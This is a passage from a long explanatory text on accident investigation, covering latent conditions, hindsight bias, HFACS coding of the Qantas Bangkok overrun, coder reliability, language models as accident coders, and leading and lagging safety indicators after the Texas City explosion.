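- Managers of the system can't control them, and most are intractable.
- Many systems share their effects.
- The more exhaustive the inquiry, the more likely it is to find them.
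- They are present in normal operation as well as before accidents, and only factors closer to the event distinguish the two.

He thought investigators might be reaching the point of diminishing returns, and that perhaps they should look again at individuals, at "the heroic as well as the hazardous acts".

The first three points fit Sydney's noise charges well, since an airline might respond to a charge in many ways, its managers can't abolish it, and it affects other airlines too. They don't fit the Qantas landing procedure well, because it concerned one manoeuvre and Qantas had written it and could change it. Young and colleagues took Reason's remarks as grounds for questioning latent conditions in general, but most of his points apply only to factors outside the organization.

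A factor can be present all the time and matter only on rare occasions, so the fifth point should not be read strictly. That reading would rule out every latent condition, because a latent condition by definition exists before the accident. Qantas pilots, for example, had been using flaps 25 and idle reverse for nearly three years. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one landing in 1,000 is on deep water, and that the procedure raises the chance of an overrun on those landings from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. In 100,000 landings, the airline would expect one overrun with the procedure and 0.1 without it. The procedure makes no difference on the other 99,900 landings, so a safety manager learns nothing about the danger from them.

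Judging a landing procedure means comparing landings on wet runways under that procedure with those under the alternative. A single airline has too few overruns on wet runways to make this comparison from its own record, so other evidence is needed, such as calculations of a 747's stopping distance. The ATSB based its case against flaps 25 and idle reverse thrust on how the aircraft had performed on the runway, which makes that case stronger than a list of management faults.

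### What outcome knowledge does to judgement

An accident investigator already knows the outcome. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, tested how knowing the outcome affects people's estimates of what was likely. He gave students in Israel 150-word accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as Britain's campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Each account came with four possible outcomes, which for the Gurkha campaign were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group learned no outcome. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as true, so three of the four read something false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

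Students who had learned no outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning on average, while those who believed that the British had won gave them 57%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across four events, and the reported outcome seemed more likely in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The students' beliefs about the outcome also changed how relevant they found the evidence. The Gurkha passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one set of students, those who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Similarly, an investigator reading an airline's files after a runway overrun may find a memo about brake costs far more significant than it seemed when it was written.

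The first experiment alone doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. An outcome is evidence, and it is reasonable to think a landing procedure is riskier after an overrun than before. Fischhoff's other two experiments dealt with this. In the second, 80 students learned an outcome and had to answer as if they didn't know it, yet their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not been told. In the third, students guessed how other people who didn't know the outcome had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. An investigator who asks what a Qantas manager should have foreseen in 1996 has much the same task as these students.

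Hindsight also distorts witnesses' memories. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the probability of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. After an accident, a manager may likewise sincerely remember having doubts that he never had.

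Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect of 0.6 standard deviations. The catalogue records the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. Hindsight bias is probably real, but we can't assume the effect is always ten points, especially for professional investigators who spend months on a case.

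A stop rule guards against hindsight bias better when the investigator doesn't have to guess what people knew. Rasmussen's rule offers no protection, because an ordinary decision starts to look abnormal once the investigator knows where it led. "Stop where nobody can act" offers little, because it is easy to go from thinking a manager could have acted to thinking he should have known to. Stopping at the organization's boundary gives crude protection, because the investigator can draw the boundary in advance and the outcome can't move it, but hindsight can still distort his judgement of the people inside.

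The counterfactual rule protects only some links from hindsight bias. Physics determines whether a 747 with flaps 30 would have stopped, regardless of what anyone foresaw. But to judge whether a risk assessment in 1996 would have identified the danger of deep water, investigators must estimate what people would have noticed without knowing about Bangkok. If hindsight added ten percentage points to each of the two human links in the invented chain above, the estimate for the risk assessment would rise from about 50% to about 65%. Chains that go further back usually contain more human links, so there are more places where hindsight bias can make them look strong.

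Young and colleagues recommended working forwards along the timeline to the event instead of backwards from it. Fischhoff explained that this might help because solving a maze backwards can hide the places where one would have got lost from the front. An investigator could also copy his first experiment by giving the 1996 proposal to experienced pilots and managers from other airlines, without mentioning any accident, and asking what they would want checked. If none of them mentioned wet runways, she should be slow to say that Qantas obviously ought to have.

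### A test for upstream factors

An investigator deciding whether to include an upstream factor among the causes of an accident could ask four questions.

1. What exactly would have been different? "A better safety culture" is too vague, whereas "flaps 30 and full reverse on wet runways" is specific enough to check. The alternative must have been available at the time.
2. Would that difference probably have prevented this accident, or made it much less likely? The investigator should estimate this over the whole chain.
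3. What evidence is there apart from the accident itself? It might be a calculation, a document from before the event, the practice of other companies, or the opinion of reviewers who don't know the outcome.
4. Can anybody change the factor now? The answer decides whether it deserves a recommendation. It has no bearing on whether the factor was a cause.

Some weaknesses will fail the second question and still be dangerous. They belong in a report under a separate heading, so that readers don't mistake them for causes. The ATSB's guidance on analysis allows for this by defining "contributing safety factor" and "safety issue" separately.

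Applied to the overrun at Bangkok, the first three questions give these results:

| Factor | What would have been different | Would it have prevented the overrun? | Evidence apart from the outcome | Among the causes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing procedure | Flaps 30 and full reverse on wet runways | Probably | Stopping performance of the aircraft | Yes |
| No proper risk assessment | An assessment that covered wet landings | Perhaps | Records of the 1996 change | Borderline |
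| Too few CASA audits | The planned number | Unlikely | What the audits examined | No |
| Sydney's noise charges | No charges | Unlikely, as Qantas also wanted the other savings | Aims of the 1996 change | No |
| Cabin communication parts in one place | Parts in separate places | No, the damage came afterwards | Design of the aircraft | No, but a safety issue |

The risk assessment is the hard case because whether it belongs in the list depends on a guess about what Qantas managers would have noticed and done. The investigator can include it and give the estimate in words, for example "an assessment might have prevented the overrun, but we cannot say that it probably would have". Readers who prefer a stricter threshold can then leave it out.

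## Coding the causes of accidents with HFACS

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a common list of categories for the causes of accidents. Without one, a regulator who wants to know how often management contributes to accidents can't simply count investigators' findings, because investigators choose their own words for causes. Sheen, for example, described the trouble at Townsend as sloppiness, while the ATSB described the trouble at Qantas as deficient procedures and training. Scott Shappell, of the FAA's medical institute, and Douglas Wiegmann, of the University of Illinois, developed HFACS from Reason's work, originally for the US Navy and Marine Corps.

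### From Reason's levels to a list of causes

Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, admired Reason's account of accidents but thought investigators could not use it as it stood. Reason named the levels at which things go wrong, but his theory "never defines what the 'holes in the cheese' really are". An investigator using it would know that supervisors matter but not what to look for in their work.

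In *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, Wiegmann and Shappell (2001) also compared their own field unfavourably with engineering. They wrote that investigators could measure a broken part and enter the result in a well-organised database, which others used to find patterns and decide what to fix. But databases of human error were full of ill-defined terms, so safety research tended to follow whatever was in fashion.

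Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann used the records of more than 300 naval aviation accidents to identify the failures that the holes in James Reason's Swiss cheese model represent. They later refined their list with data from the other armed services and civil agencies. The standard version has 19 categories at four levels.

| Level | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based error | Missing an item on a checklist |
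| | Decision error | Choosing to fly through a thunderstorm |
| | Perceptual error | Descending too low over dark ground that looks further away than it is |
| | Routine violation | Habitually flying in weather that the pilot is not cleared for |
| | Exceptional violation | Flying under a bridge, once |
| Preconditions | Physical environment | Heavy rain |
| | Technological environment | A confusing display |
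| | Adverse mental state | Tiredness, distraction or overconfidence |
| | Adverse physiological state | Illness or disorientation |
| | Physical or mental limitation | Too little time to react |
| | Crew resource mismanagement | Poor teamwork in the cockpit or with controllers |
| | Personal readiness | Reporting for duty after ignoring the rest rules |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision | Failing to provide training or guidance |
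| | Planned inappropriate operations | Pairing two inexperienced pilots for a night flight in bad weather |
| | Failure to correct a known problem | Letting a pilot fly whom the supervisor knows to be unsafe |
| | Supervisory violation | Letting a pilot fly without a current qualification |
| Organizational influences | Resource management | Cutting the training budget |
| | Organizational climate | Confusion over who is in charge |
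| | Organizational process | Schedules, procedures or incentives that encourage haste |

The version that Shappell and Wiegmann published in 2000 lacked the categories for physical and technological environment. Its lowest level covers Reason's errors and violations, with slips and lapses grouped as skill-based errors. The three levels above it cover latent conditions. A pilot's breach of the rest rules is therefore classified under personal readiness, not violations, because it happens outside the cockpit and has no immediate effect. When coders find a routine violation, they must also examine the higher levels, because habitual rule-breaking usually lasts only while supervisors tolerate it. An example is the Eastern Air Lines mechanics who signed for seals they had not fitted.

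The list limits what coders can record about latent conditions in two ways. First, Shappell and Wiegmann drew failed or absent defences as the last layer in their diagram but gave them no categories, although defences were part of Reason's account. A coder could record the Herald's missing indicator lights only by classifying the managers' refusal to buy them. Second, many of the upper categories have names containing critical words such as "inadequate" and "inappropriate". The manager of the invented hospital, who sensibly put his extra nurse on the evening shift, fits only under a neutral name such as resource management. Shappell and Wiegmann also still wrote of "latent failures" three years after Reason had changed the term to "latent conditions".

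### Coding the overrun at Bangkok

The Bangkok overrun is a good exercise in HFACS coding because the ATSB documented it at every level. A coder takes one finding at a time, chooses a level and then picks a category within it. The table gives a plausible code for each finding, along with any alternative that another careful coder might prefer.

| Finding | Plausible code | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
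| Crew did not consider water on the runway | Decision error | Adverse mental state |
| Crew flew the approach high and fast | Skill-based error | None obvious |
| Captain cancelled the go-around without a word | Decision error | Crew resource mismanagement, or a violation |
| Nobody selected reverse thrust | Skill-based error | Crew resource mismanagement |
| Heavy rain | Physical environment | None |
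| Qantas trained its pilots poorly for wet runways | Inadequate supervision | Resource management |
| Qantas had a deficient wet-runway procedure | Organizational process | Inadequate supervision |
| Managers made no proper risk assessment | Organizational process | None obvious |
| CASA had deficient rules and surveillance | None | Organizational process |

The captain's action is hard to code because people disagree about what it was. A coder who thinks the captain weighed the situation and chose badly will enter a decision error. One who focuses on the captain's silence will enter crew resource mismanagement, which moves the cause up a level, from an act to a precondition. A coder who treats "never reverse a go-around" as a rule might enter a violation, though that requires wilful disregard of the rule.

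Two coders could classify a training problem differently while both following the instructions, because Wiegmann and Shappell mentioned training in their descriptions of both inadequate supervision and resource management. The choice decides whether the accident counts as a failure of supervision or of the organization.

The standard HFACS list has no category for CASA, because the list's highest level is the organization that flies the aircraft. Anyone who uses the list therefore stops the analysis at the organization's boundary, one of the stop rules discussed above, perhaps without noticing.

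Shappell and Wiegmann's own examples overlap in the same way. They illustrated crew resource mismanagement with an airliner that crashed in the Florida Everglades in 1972 while the crew were busy with a burnt-out indicator light and nobody was watching the altitude. Their classic example of a skill-based error is a crew so fixated on a burnt-out warning light that they fail to notice their descent. They also listed fixation on a task as an adverse mental state. These examples are consistent because an accident can have several codes, but a coder classifying a single finding could justify any of the three categories.

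### The accident records

By 2000, analysts had applied HFACS to about 1,000 U.S. military aviation accidents. In the best-documented civil test, Wiegmann and Shappell studied the 119 accidents involving scheduled U.S. airlines between 1990 and 1996 in which the crew had played some part. The NTSB had identified 319 human causes in these accidents. An aviation psychologist and a commercial pilot coded the causes independently, then settled their differences by discussion.

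All 319 causes fit into a category on the list, but this is weaker support than it seems because categories as broad as "decision error" and "organizational process" can cover almost anything.

| Share of accidents with at least one | Larger airlines (44 accidents) | Commuter airlines (75) | All (119) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based error | 64% | 59% | 61% |
| Crew resource mismanagement | 41% | 23% | 29% |
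| Any supervisory cause | 2% | 9% | 7% |
| Any organizational cause | 20% | 4% | 10% |

(The last two figures in the final column are calculated from those for the two groups.) Decision errors occurred in 29% of the accidents and violations in 27%. Coders attributed none of the accidents to organizational climate or personal readiness. Only 16% of the accidents had any cause above the level of preconditions.

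Wiegmann and Shappell suggested that supervisors and organizations may matter less in commercial aviation than Reason's theory implies, or that they may matter just as much but investigators seldom identify them. The data can't show which explanation is right, because the coders classified only the causes that the NTSB had already named.

An accident that Shappell and Wiegmann had discussed a year earlier shows what this rule can exclude. In January 1982 an airliner took off from Washington in icing conditions with too little thrust and crashed into the Potomac. The first officer had said that the engine instruments did not look normal, but the captain repeatedly rebuffed him. Shappell and Wiegmann suspected that the airline had paired the two poorly, which would be a planned inappropriate operation. They noted that the accident report did not specifically address the pairing, so a coder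 who used only the report's causes would leave that category blank.

The choice of accidents also lowers the figures for the upper levels of HFACS. Wiegmann and Shappell excluded accidents due solely to maintenance error, and latent conditions often affect aircraft through maintenance. Their 16% applies to accidents involving the crew, as the NTSB explained them in the 1990s, and is not an estimate of how often organizations contribute to accidents.

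The same problem affects small private aircraft even more. *Cause Analysis of Unsafe Acts of Pilots in General Aviation Accidents*, a study of 109 accidents in China between 1996 and 2021, objects that few researchers had examined management and organizational factors. Many such flights may involve little organization to examine, because the pilot is flying his own aeroplane for pleasure.

### Links between the levels

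If Reason was right that the effects of poor decisions pass down through an organisation, accidents with a cause at one level should have particular causes at the level below more often than other accidents do. In *Evaluation of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, an ATSB report on HFACS as a predictive model, Inglis, Smithson and colleagues (2010) described HFACS as based on a chain-of-events theory. If such a theory is right, accident records should show this pattern.

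In 2006, Wen-Chin Li and Don Harris reported that pilots' errors in 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force over 24 years were statistically associated with inadequacies at higher levels of the organization. They took this as support for Reason's theory. Their set of accidents was much larger than the American civil one, and it all came from a single organization, so differences between airlines could not have produced the result.

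Supervisory and teamwork causes can appear linked in HFACS data because some accident reports are more thorough than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators write 100 thorough reports and 100 brief ones, and that supervision and teamwork have no connection. The thorough reports list a supervisory cause 60% of the time and a teamwork cause 60% of the time, while the brief ones list each 10% of the time. In the combined records, 53% of the accidents with a supervisory cause also have a teamwork cause, against 25% of the others, only because some investigators wrote more. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare reports of similar depth or use evidence about supervision collected before the accidents.

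### Whether coders agree

Wiegmann and Shappell measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of causes on which the coders agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The coders' kappa was 0.71, which is conventionally considered good. If the expected chance agreement were 15%, for example, the coders would have agreed on about 75% of the 319 causes and differed on about 80.

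Some studies of military accidents had found nearly complete agreement among coders. Wiegmann and Shappell thought this might be because the coders had privileged, highly detailed information, or because the definitions and examples suited military flying better.

The largest favourable test is *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* by Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016). They asked 125 safety professionals from two-day training workshops to classify 95 causes from real industrial accidents, five for each of the 19 categories, straight after the training and again two weeks later. The researchers judged the scheme reliable both between people and over time. Wiegmann and Shappell were among them, which doesn't make the result wrong, but the test conditions made reliable classification easier. The participants were recently trained and didn't have to identify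 the causes themselves, and the causes were spread evenly across the categories.

Olsen, a critic of the scheme, tested it under conditions closer to those of a small organization. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011), military air traffic controllers and human factors specialists both showed low agreement at the category level, so expertise in psychology evidently did not make coding reliable.

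*Coding ATC Incident Data Using HFACS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2011) appears to report the same trial, under nearly the same title and with an abstract that opens in the same words. It gives 36.1% agreement among four controllers and 34.5% among three specialists, after each had worked through a self-paced training book. The journal has since retracted the paper, so these figures deserve little weight. The paper also attributes a figure of 39.9% to an earlier test of the Australian military's adaptation of HFACS, which Olsen conducted with Steven Shorrock, one of the four critics of the Bangkok inquiry.

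Researchers dispute whether adaptations of HFACS are reliable. The US Department of Defense added about 150 finer codes, called nanocodes, beneath the categories. In 2015 Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed 14 studies and concluded that reported reliability ranged from acceptable to unacceptable. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter to the journal that eight of the 14 had not specifically examined reliability and that five of the other six had found the scheme unreliable. He accused the reviewers of misrepresenting three of those five by relying on an overall score, which he said was high because coders agreed in rejecting nanocodes that plainly did not apply.

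A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Two coders each choose 5 of 147 nanocodes for an accident and have only one choice in common. They agree on that code and on the 138 that neither chose, which is 95% of the list. But they agree on only one of the nine codes that at least one of them chose.

In one of the disputed studies, *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2011), O'Connor and Walker had 204 military safety students work in 30 groups as mock accident boards, because real investigators work in teams. By Burnham's account, they too found that the overall score was acceptable but agreement on the actual causes was not.

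Shappell replied that nanocodes are not HFACS and that it was unwise to discard the framework rather than cut the number of codes. Burnham's employer, the Air Force, had already stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because it found the Defense Department's version unreliable.

Shappell's reply answers the worst results but not Olsen's, which came from the original 19 categories. The evidence so far suggests that coders agree fairly well when they are well trained and the causes are clear-cut, but not when they learn the scheme from a workbook and apply it to everyday incident reports. This matters most to a safety manager when the coders change. If the share of incidents coded as involving violations rises from 20% to 30% in the year a new analyst takes over, the increase may reflect a difference between analysts.

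### Language models as coders

The 19 categories remain the standard form of HFACS in research, while the Defense Department continues to revise its own version. The department's Version 8.0 calls violations "known deviations" and places training among the preconditions, so the poor training at Qantas would now move down a level. Recent attempts to automate the coding with language models also use Version 8.0. These models could code thousands of reports that nobody has time to read.

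*Accident investigation via LLMs reasoning* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompted to reason through the HFACS categories step by step, surpassed human experts in inferring certain pilot errors from witness narratives of light-aircraft accidents. The iHuman Lab's *Human Factor Analysis of Helicopter Accidents using Large Language Models* compares six prompting methods on 215 fatal helicopter accidents. The best method let the model explore several lines of reasoning and backtrack.

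Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, measured success more strictly. They further trained Llama 3.1, a small model that anyone may modify, by rewarding correct codes. After this training, it produced exactly the right set of codes for 18% of 100 real accidents, up from 4%. GPT-5-mini did so for 7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 12%. The trained model got at least one code right in 88% of cases, but this is an easy test. A program that always answered "skill-based error" would have passed it on 61% of Wiegmann and Shappell's accidents.

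An exact match, by contrast, is hard even for people. If two human coders agree on each cause 75% of the time, they will agree on all three causes of an accident only about 42% of the time. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Ahmadi and colleagues used only the unsafe acts and preconditions levels, on the ground that accidents to private aircraft rarely include organizational factors. The GPT-4o study covered the same two levels. These studies therefore do not show that a model can code the decisions of supervisors and managers. Even a perfect model could code only what the investigator wrote down, so better models would not fill in these upper levels.

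### Detecting latent conditions or sorting them

In most published studies, coders use HFACS to group causes that somebody else has already found. Shappell, in his reply to Burnham, described this as typical of the studies he had reviewed.

HFACS could also serve as a checklist during an investigation. An investigator who has to consider "planned inappropriate operations" may ask who paired the two pilots, a question the Potomac report did not specifically address. Shappell and Wiegmann claimed that methods based on HFACS had improved the quantity and quality of the information military investigators gathered, which is plausible, but they gave no figures. Testing the claim would mean giving the same evidence to two groups of investigators, only one of which had the checklist, and comparing the latent conditions they found. O'Connor and Walker's study of mock boards came close to this design,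 but it tested whether the boards agreed with one another.

A checklist will also lead investigators to find a supervisory failing in every accident if they feel obliged to put something in every box. Young and colleagues had already complained of this habit.

Coded accident records can sometimes show a weakness that no single inquiry would. Wiegmann and Shappell found that the share of accidents involving poor teamwork stayed roughly constant from 1990 to 1996, although the FAA and the airlines had spent heavily on teamwork training for crews. They suspected that the training was weak, since much of it took place in classrooms with no simulator practice afterwards. However, about 17 accidents a year were too few to show a modest improvement, so the training may have done some good. If it was as weak as they suspected, it was a latent condition across the whole industry.

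## Finding latent conditions before an accident: leading and lagging indicators

HFACS coders classify data only from accidents that have already happened. Reason wanted specialists to find latent failures beforehand, and his 1990 test for the pathogen metaphor required general indicators of a system's health with a proven link to accidents. Hazardous industries have since produced many indicators, but evidence linking them to accidents is much harder to get.

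### Four feedback loops

Reason described four possible sources for such indicators, which he called feedback loops. Each would give the people in charge information from a different stage in an accident's development.

- Loop 1 carries reports of accidents and lost-time injuries (injuries that keep somebody off work). Most systems already have it. Reason thought it usually supplied too little information, too late.
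- Loop 2 carries the results of audits in which observers look for unsafe acts. In practice, he wrote, the results usually reach only the lower, supervisory levels.
- Loops 3 and 4 would carry information about latent failures, such as overloaded crews or a department that schedules work badly. Companies rarely had either.

At Townsend, the directors would have learned very little about the bow doors from loop 1 before 6 March 1987, because ships nearly always sailed with them shut. Loop 2 could have shown how often an officer left the vehicle deck without checking. Loops 3 and 4 could have shown that chief officers had to do two jobs in different places at once.

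The company's own captains told managers that the bridge needed indicator lights, but the managers turned the request down. Reason wrote that feedback makes a system safer only if somebody acts on it in time. He therefore proposed two general signs of a system's health: how varied and sensitive its feedback is, and how its senior executives respond. He and colleagues later developed Tripod-Delta for the oil company Shell. This questionnaire scores failure types, such as poor training or design, before an accident happens.

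### A model that nobody can refute

Reason, Hollnagel and Paries (2006) admitted in *Revisiting the "Swiss Cheese" Model of Accidents*, a paper for the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, that standard methods cannot refute the model. No accident record would force a defender of the model to give it up, because he could attribute an explosion at a well-run plant to undiscovered latent conditions, and thirty years of safe operation at a badly run plant to the lack of the right trigger.

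The general claim that accidents have latent conditions is hard to refute, but this defect is less serious than it sounds. The claim that diseases have causes is just as hard to refute, and medicine advances by testing more specific claims, such as that one bacterium causes stomach ulcers. A safety researcher could similarly test whether shipping companies that refuse their captains' requests for safety equipment have serious incidents more often over the next five years than companies that grant them, and might find that they don't. Reason's 1990 test requires specific claims like this one, and the model's usefulness depends on how many of them hold up.

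Many published claims about latent conditions are weaker than this because the evidence covers only how often investigators found some weakness after accidents, not how common it was elsewhere.

### Nine disasters out of ten

Suppose an industry has 1,000 sites and 10 of them will have a disaster. A weakness, such as a habit of ignoring minor alarms, is present at 9 of those 10 sites and at 300 of the other 990.

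| | Disaster | No disaster | All sites | Share with a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness present | 9 | 300 | 309 | 2.9% |
| Weakness absent | 1 | 690 | 691 | 0.14% |
| All sites | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1% |

Investigators will find the weakness in 90% of disasters, but only 9 of the 309 sites that have it will suffer one. An inspector who predicted a disaster at every site with the weakness would be wrong about 97% of the time. Investigators tend not to notice this because they visit only the 9 sites that had disasters, and hindsight bias makes the weakness look like an obvious warning.

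The weakness still matters, because a site that has it is about 20 times as likely to have a disaster as a site that doesn't. If the weakness causes the whole difference, removing it from all 309 sites would cut their expected disasters from 9 to about 0.4, or one fewer for every 36 sites repaired. Whether the repairs are worth making depends on their price. At £50,000 a site, preventing a disaster costs £1.8 million, which is less than most industrial disasters cost. At £50 million a site, it costs £1.8 billion, and the money might save more lives elsewhere.

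So a poor predictor can be well worth removing. Nobody knows which house will catch fire, but smoke alarms are still a good purchase.

Suppose that 891 of the 990 sites without a disaster have the weakness, instead of 300. Investigators still find it in 90% of disasters. But 9 of the 900 sites with the weakness have a disaster, and so does 1 of the 100 sites without it. The rate is 1% in both groups, so removing the weakness would not reduce the risk of disaster. Investigators who study only disasters can't distinguish this industry from the first, because the two differ only in how many sites without a disaster have the weakness.

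Even the twentyfold difference in the first industry doesn't prove that the weakness is a cause. Old plants may have both careless attitudes to alarms and corroded pipes, in which case retraining the operators wouldn't fix the pipes. A researcher would want to compare plants of similar age, or see what happened at sites that had corrected the weakness.

This is harder because disasters are rare. A regulator with 100 such sites instead of 1,000 would expect one disaster and might well see none, so it could not measure the link. It has to track something more common, as BP did with injuries, and hope that it is correlated with disasters.

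### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. A level gauge gave a false reading and a high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed into a vent stack and escaped into the open air, where its vapour exploded. The blast injured about 180 people and killed 15 contractors, who were working in or near temporary office trailers that the refinery had put too close to the unit.

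The refinery had been doing well by the measure its managers watched most closely, its injury rate. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2007) reported that the 2004 rate was the lowest in the refinery's history, although three workers had died in accidents there that year. Other information suggested that the refinery was unsafe. The vent stack involved in the explosion had released flammable vapour in eight earlier incidents since 1994. Consultants who surveyed the staff shortly before the explosion found an exceptional degree of fear of a catastrophe. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 warned that someone would probably be killed there within the next 12 to 18 months.

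BP then appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The Baker Panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of good process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. This mistake had given the company false confidence.

Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls, cuts and strained backs. Handrails and gloves reduce these injuries but do not fix a faulty level gauge on a tower. A refinery might also go decades between major explosions, so in nearly every year the risk of one does not affect the injury count. An injury rate is a good measure of everyday injuries, but BP mistakenly treated it as a measure of explosion risk. Four years before the explosion, Reason, Carthey and de Leval had described this mistake as the pursuit of the wrong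 kind of excellence.

### Where leading ends and lagging begins

The Baker Panel recommended that BP use both leading and lagging indicators. A lagging indicator, such as an injury rate, counts harm or failures that have already happened. A leading indicator, such as the share of safety inspections done on time, measures the state of defences and practices before harm occurs. Some measures fit both definitions. If a maintenance crew tests 50 alarms and finds that 4 don't work, the result counts failures that have already happened, but it also describes the state of a defence before anyone has come to harm.

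In *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009), Andrew Hopkins, who later defended Reason's model against Leveson and Dekker, compared how the Baker Panel and the British regulator used "leading" and "lagging" and found the usage inconsistent. He concluded that the label matters little, and that a company should measure how well its controls against major hazards are working and not worry about which kind of indicator it has.

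*Safety Science* published his article with replies. Reason's collaborator John Wreathall titled his reply *Leading? Lagging? Whatever!* Urban Kjellén proposed a stricter definition, under which an indicator is leading only if it changes before the level of risk does. Johnny Dyreborg defended the distinction, arguing that the two kinds should be causally related, with a leading indicator measuring something that affects the lagging one.

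Kjellén's definition is the most demanding. The four broken alarms don't meet it, because the risk rose when the alarms broke, before anybody tested them. A cut in the maintenance budget would qualify, because the alarms are still working on the day of the cut. Few measures that companies call leading would meet this definition.

Most of the difficulty goes away if "leading" and "lagging" describe a measure's relation to a particular event, because the same measure can then lead one event and lag another.

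| Measure | Leads | Lags |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarm tests done on time | Alarms that fail unnoticed | Decisions about maintenance staff |
| Alarms that fail when tested | Releases that nobody stops | Missed or careless maintenance |
| Releases of vapour that don't ignite | Explosions | Failures of alarms and valves |
| Days lost to injuries | Little that bears on explosions | Falls, cuts and strains |

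Indicators higher in the table give earlier warning but predict harm with less certainty, because more has to go wrong between the measure and the harm. For a safety manager, it is therefore more important to know what an indicator predicts, and how strongly, than whether it is classed as "leading".

### The British guide and the American standard

In 2006 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, published *Developing process safety indicators* with the Chemical Industries Association. Under the method in this guide, usually known as HSG254, a company first identifies the accidents that could happen and the control systems that prevent them, such as inspection, alarms or staff training. For each system it decides what success looks like and sets a lagging indicator that shows when the system has failed to achieve it. It then picks the few activities essential to the system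 and sets a leading indicator for each. HSE called this pairing of indicators "dual assurance".

Paired leading and lagging indicators are useful mainly when they disagree. For the Herald, the lagging indicator might have been the number of sailings with the bow doors open, and the leading indicator might have been the share of sailings on which an officer confirmed that they were shut. If officers nearly always confirmed it but ships still left with open doors, the check was a formality, like the Eastern mechanics' signatures for seals they had not fitted. If officers seldom confirmed it but the doors were always shut, the company had been depending on the assistant bosun to shut them. Townsend was in roughly this situation, and an injury count would never have shown it.

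After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called for a national standard, and the American Petroleum Institute published one in 2010. Its Recommended Practice 754 sorts events and measures into a four-tier pyramid. Tier 1 covers the most serious releases of material from tanks and pipes, such as those that cause a death, and Tier 2 covers lesser releases. Tier 3 counts challenges to safety systems, such as a pressure relief valve having to open. Tier 4 measures the discipline of operations and management, for example by counting overdue inspections. Companies report the top two tiers publicly and use the lower two mainly within each site.

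A pyramid suggests that the minor events near the bottom are small versions of the disasters at the top, so reducing them will prevent disasters. This is true only if they share causes. A relief valve that opens too often may well be an early sign of an explosion, but a twisted ankle is not. The standard improves on injury rates because it excludes injuries of that kind.

Even Tier 1 counts are hard to interpret at a single site. Suppose, with invented figures, that a refinery averages two Tier 1 events a year and its safety never changes. By chance alone, it will have none in about 14% of years and four or more in another 14%. A manager could be rewarded or dismissed because of these swings without having affected the risk. Companies can pool figures from many sites to show industry trends, but the pooled figures give little indication of which refinery has the faulty alarm.

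### Do surveys and audits predict accidents?

Researchers have tested one indicator, safety climate, often enough to estimate how well it predicts injuries. Safety climate is employees' shared perception of how much priority their workplace gives to safety, and a questionnaire can measure it in an afternoon. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, pooled the existing studies and separated those that measured climate before injuries from those that measured it afterwards. Climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of about −0.24, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Injuries predicted later climate slightly better, at about −0.29.

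A correlation of −0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in injuries. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 58% of workplaces with below-average climate would have above-average injuries, compared with 50% by chance. This is useful to an insurer with thousands of clients but nearly useless for judging one factory. The correlation of −0.29 suggests that people partly infer their employer's attitude from the accidents they have seen, which would make a climate score both a leading and a lagging indicator.

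These studies come closest to the demonstration Reason asked for because they cover many kinds of workplace, but most of them count everyday injuries. After Texas City, nobody can assume that the factors that predict minor injuries also predict explosions. The fear that consultants found among the refinery's staff is an exception, but it is one case, and other refineries may have had frightened workers but no explosion.

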